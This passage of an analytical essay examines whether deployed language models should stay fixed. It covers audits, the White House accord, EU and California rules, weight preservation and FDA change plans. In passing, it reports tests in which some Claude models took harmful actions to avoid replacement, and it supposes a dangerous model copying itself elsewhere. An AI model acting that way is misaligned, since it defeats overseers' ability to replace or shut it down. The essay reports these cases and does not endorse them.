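Slot machines are easier to regulate than language models because the regulator can state exactly what it wants. In Nevada, every wager must have a theoretical payout of at least 75%, and the laboratory can calculate that figure from the program. Nobody can calculate a language model's mistakes this way, so a matching hash would show only that the model was the one somebody had tested. Even for slot machines, Nevada's regulation states that approval does not certify safety.

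AI auditors also lack the legal powers of gambling regulators. No law lets them take two copies of a new model to their own laboratory at the developer's expense, or stop a release until they have finished. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products. Auditors who want to see more have to negotiate individual contracts, and the developer can influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish.

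The paper proposes four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally impossible for now. A check that the developer isn't secretly serving customers a different model would have to approach those levels, because it has to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

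Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading "within days or weeks" as companies adjust models and the software around them. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it is valid and to expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a safety certificate could name a weight commitment, a system prompt and a set of filters, and lapse as soon as a new measurement appeared in the transparency log. They also recommend continuous automated monitoring for configuration changes.

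Many auditors depend on income from the companies they audit. The paper suggests that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and that a separate body supervise the auditors. Nevada avoids part of this problem because a state laboratory can do the inspection itself, although the Harris case shows that public employment doesn't guarantee honesty.

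### The auditors promised to the White House

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision. Internal controls monitor whether models behave as intended and what they can do, including dangers from hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them again, and independent board members receive reports from everyone involved.

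The accord had no deadlines at first. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may start work before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no date to finish by and that the commitments remain voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

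None of the published commitments requires an auditor to check that a released model stays the same. A company could meet them all while replacing a model every week, as long as it monitored each replacement properly. An auditor could add this check when testing internal controls, for instance by recording each model's weight commitment and comparing it with what the servers are running.

### What the law requires when a model changes

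The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system. The assessment establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the provider can often carry it out itself. A change counts as a substantial modification if it happens after the system goes on sale or into use, the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

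The definition depends on a change's effects, so a change to the weights that leaves compliance and purpose unaffected doesn't count, while a new system prompt could. The Act also exempts certain planned changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider described them in its original assessment. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and many uses of language models will never be high-risk. Separately, developers of general-purpose models must keep their technical documentation up to date and show it to regulators on request. Regulators could use this documentation to trace a change, but the hospital has no right to see it.

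California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, covering details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

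SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in a published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. This at least makes the developer's threshold public, and the law forbids large developers to make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. By the deposit calculation, a single fine of that size could not deter a change worth $2 million, even if detection were certain.

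Both laws let developers change their models, but they set conditions for some changes and require developers to document others. A developer that wants to promise more than the laws require has to bind itself by contract, deposit or technical means.

### Why a fixed model can be the worse choice

A model that cannot change keeps every flaw it had at release. If the hospital's model mixes up two drugs with similar names, staff can learn to check for the mistake, but a tired doctor will eventually miss it. The developer may have known for years how to correct it. In an extreme case, the funds in Parity's wallets stayed frozen because the code could not be changed.

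Attackers benefit from a fixed target. A jailbreak that works today will still work on the same weights in five years, and people will have shared many others by then. If the promise covers only the weights, the developer can respond with better filters. Filters help when the attack has a recognisable form, but they can't easily correct a model that gives subtly bad advice in response to an ordinary question.

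A fixed model's knowledge also goes out of date. In April 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, after a later trial failed to show that it worked. A model trained only on text from before that date would still describe Makena as an approved treatment. The developer could let the model search a current database, but that would change the serving configuration, and the model might still rely on what it learned in training. Customers whose rivals keep improving also have reason to want new models, as the Washington court suggested in its remark about amber.

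In rare cases, even keeping a copy might be dangerous. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* considers a model that turns out to be dangerously good at making biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. The developer would need to shut it down quickly. Haggstrom argues that if the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights would be reckless, because someone could steal them or the AI could copy itself elsewhere. Anthropic should then break its promise to preserve them.

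This is a good argument for an exception, but the exception needs careful wording. If the developer alone could declare a model too dangerous to keep, the developer could escape its promise whenever it became inconvenient. Requiring an outside body to agree would make this harder, though it would also slow the response in an emergency. Escrow adds to the danger of keeping such a model, because a second organisation holds a copy that somebody could steal.

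An exception for dangerous models also weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for promising to preserve weights. Anthropic reports that in tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it. The company hopes that preserving weights will make such behaviour less likely. But the promise would not reassure a dangerous model that could expect to be destroyed, even though that model's behaviour would matter most.

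### Keeping the weights and keeping the service

Storing a model costs far less than continuing to serve it. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing the 140 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion weights costs about $34 a year. Keeping eight GPUs ready to answer questions, at $3 an hour each, costs about $210,000 a year. That works out to 21 cents per request if customers send a million requests a year, but $210 per request if they send only a thousand. The largest models need more hardware, and a reliable service needs spare machines.

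The difference in cost explains the limits of Anthropic's promise, which the company calls "a small and low-cost first step". In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praises the promise for going further than other AI companies had, but says a practical way to preserve some access to old models still has to be found.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, keeping it available after retirement to paying users of its chat service and to developers who ask for access. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of the model, and it has not promised to do the same for other models. Customers therefore can't infer that another model will remain available after its retirement date.

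Users can lose access to a model even when nobody alters its weights, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but soon brought it back for paying customers after many users protested. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and they had 15 days' notice. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, where Ristea and Mavroudis were measuring it until May.

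For someone who used GPT-4o only in ChatGPT, removing the model had much the same effect as replacing it. For a researcher, the difference is large, because the developer can bring back a preserved model so that others can repeat an old experiment. This is possible only if someone also keeps the serving software and hardware that can run the model, so a serious promise to preserve it should include those or regular tests on newer machines.

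Outsiders can check that a developer still has the weights without getting a copy. On the day of release, a trusted inspector visits the developer, chooses 50 secret random numbers and computes

*c*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ‖ weights)

for each number *r*ᵢ. The inspector takes away only the numbers and the results. Every year the inspector reveals one number and asks the developer for the matching result. The developer can't calculate it in advance, and can't calculate it at all if part of the file is missing. A correct answer shows that somebody the developer can reach still has the full weights. It doesn't oblige the developer to let anyone use them, and after 50 years the inspector would need to come back.

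### Fixed versions with new successors

A developer can improve a model without altering any released version by publishing each improvement under a new name. Dated snapshots are meant to work this way. The hospital can stay with its tested version while other customers move to the new one, and the developer doesn't have to predict which improvements it will want.

The arrangement would have handled OpenAI's sycophantic update fairly well. Users who had chosen the earlier GPT-4o would have kept it, and OpenAI could have withdrawn the new version when the complaints arrived. Grok's sexualised images of minors are a harder case, because leaving the faulty version available would have been unacceptable. But xAI could have withdrawn that version and released a corrected one under another name, so that researchers and regulators would know which model produced the images. A developer can therefore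 promise never to alter a version while keeping the right to withdraw it.

The hospital would be safe from secret changes but exposed to sudden withdrawal. It could prepare by testing a second model in advance, or by arranging for an escrow agent to release the old model if the developer withdrew it because of cost. Releasing a model that was withdrawn for safety reasons would defeat the purpose of withdrawing it.

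### How much notice a customer needs

A notice period is useful only if it is long enough for the customer to test a replacement. If the hospital wants a doctor to check 3,000 letters from a new model at five minutes each, the work takes 250 hours, or about seven weeks for one person working full-time. OpenAI's usual six months' notice for developers would be enough, but the 15 days that ChatGPT users had would not. The period should also begin only when the replacement is available to test.

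Emergencies need a different rule, and Nevada's approach to slot machines would work fairly well here. The developer could make an urgent change at once with permission from an outside body, then publish a full explanation within 15 days. If the outside body found no real emergency, the developer could lose its deposit. This would discourage false emergencies without leaving customers exposed to a known danger for six months.

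### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA faces a similar conflict between stability and improvement in medical devices that use AI. A significant change to a device normally needs a new application, which would be slow for a manufacturer that wants to retrain its software every few months. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

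Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer should list the specific modifications it intends to make, describe how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The device has to keep its original intended use.

In an invented example, software that looks for bleeding in brain scans finds 92% of cases. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners. Before each release, the manufacturer would have to test the new version on 1,000 scans with bleeding that it had not used in training. If the new version found fewer than 92% of the cases or raised more false alarms than the old one, the old version would stay in use.

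How much protection the plan gives depends on the details of the test. If each version could be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could reduce the detection rate from 92% to 82% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original prevents this. On 1,000 scans, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a manufacturer that trained 20 equally good versions and picked the one with the best score might choose one whose result was up to about 1.6 points too high by chance. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a final test on fresh scans.

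Such plans suit a device with one purpose and a measurable result. A general-purpose language model has neither, and its developer can't list every use in which an update might do harm. The hospital and the developer could still agree on a plan for the letters alone. It might fix the weights and system prompt, let the developer add filters against new jailbreaks at any time, and require each filter to block no more than one in 1,000 letters from an agreed test set. If the developer wanted to change the weights, it would have to notify the hospital, and the hospital would have to test the model again. But the hospital can only refuse to sign or switch to another supplier, while the FDA can refuse a plan or take a device off the market.
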